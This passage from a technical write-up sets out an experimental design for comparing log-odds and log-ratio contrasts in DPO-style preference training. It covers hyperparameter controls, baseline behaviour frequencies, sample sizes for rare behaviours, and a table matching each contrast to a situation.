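This also roughly matches the margins of pairs near the median, and therefore their loss factors. Only the difference in shape remains. It leads to the testable prediction that log-odds should suppress predictable rejected text, such as a stock apology, more strongly than the log-ratio does, and should act more weakly on unpredictable text.

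**3. A control for scale.** A third group of runs uses the log-ratio with a different value of a. If this changes behaviour as much as switching to log-odds does, the contrast has no more effect than an ordinary tuning decision. As Kruzhilov points out, β also multiplies the size of each update, so the groups should be compared both at the end of training and at checkpoints with the same KL divergence from the starting model.

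Each group needs the same small grid of learning rates. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that the settings with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those that did best on benchmarks. Settings should therefore be chosen using a quality measure fixed in advance, on prompts that are not in the final test. Each group also needs several random seeds, because two runs with the same loss can behave differently.

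**4. Grouping behaviours by baseline frequency.** Before preference training, the experimenter samples answers from the starting model and sorts behaviours into rare (below 1%), common (10% to 90%) and nearly universal (above 95%). A rare behaviour might be refusing a harmless request, a common one using a bulleted list, and a nearly universal one replying in the user's language.

Behaviours also need to be grouped by the likelihood of their text, because ORPO's slope depends on that likelihood and not on how often the behaviour occurs. A stock refusal might appear in only 1% of answers and still have a length-normalised likelihood of 0.95. Each behaviour therefore needs a baseline for both its rate and the typical likelihood of the text that expresses it.

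**5. Rare behaviours need large samples.** If a behaviour has a true rate of 0.1%, the chance that 3,000 independent answers contain no instance of it is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if 3,000 answers contain no instance, the rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The answers should come from many different prompts, since repeated answers to one prompt give little information about behaviour on other prompts.

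Comparing two rare rates takes far more data. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.1% and 0.2% requires about 23,500 answers from each group. At these rates, an automatic classifier that wrongly flags 0.5% of answers would produce more false alarms than real cases, so people should read the answers it flags.

**6. Report the rates and three comparisons.** The results might look like this:

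| Behaviour | Before | Log-ratio | Log-odds | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4 points | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Common | 40% | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Nearly universal | 98% | 97% | 99% | 2 points | 1.02 | 3.1 |

The last three columns compare log-odds training with log-ratio training. The difference shows the largest effect on the common behaviour, the risk ratio on the rare one, and the odds ratio on the nearly universal one. Reporting only one of these measures would in effect emphasise one behaviour over the others.

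The contrast matters for a behaviour if the gap between the groups is clearly larger than both the variation between seeds and the effect of changing the scale. If log-odds and the log-ratio give the same results even for highly predictable text, there is little reason to expect a difference elsewhere.

### Which contrast suits which situation

Until someone runs a test that changes only the contrast, the choice between odds, probability ratios and log-ratios has to be based on the arithmetic of the losses and on experiments that usually changed several things at once.

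| Situation | Contrast to prefer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers, whole-response likelihoods | Log-ratio | Log-odds give almost the same number |
| One-token answers with only two options | Either | Log-odds only double the scale |
| General chat, length-normalised likelihoods | Either, with β tuned | Tuned ORPO and SimPO perform about equally well |
| Little supervised fine-tuning data | Log-ratio with a reference model | DPO and IPO did better with 1% to 5% of the data |
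| Rejected answers are predictable stock text | Log-odds of length-normalised likelihoods, as a trial | The push does not fade as it does under a log-ratio, but direct evidence on behaviour is lacking |
| Preferred answers are nearly certain and must stay so | Either, with a fine-tuning term | The term has better evidence than log-odds, though it can lower win rates |
| Labels may badly misjudge rare answers | Raw ratio plus log-ratio | It limits how much more likely any answer can become |
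| Many epochs on the same pairs | SquaredPO's (log z)/z | Performance held up over four epochs while DPO's fell |
| Nearly unanimous labels | Log-ratio with a finite target, as in IPO or cDPO | Log-odds of the likelihoods do not stop the margin from growing |
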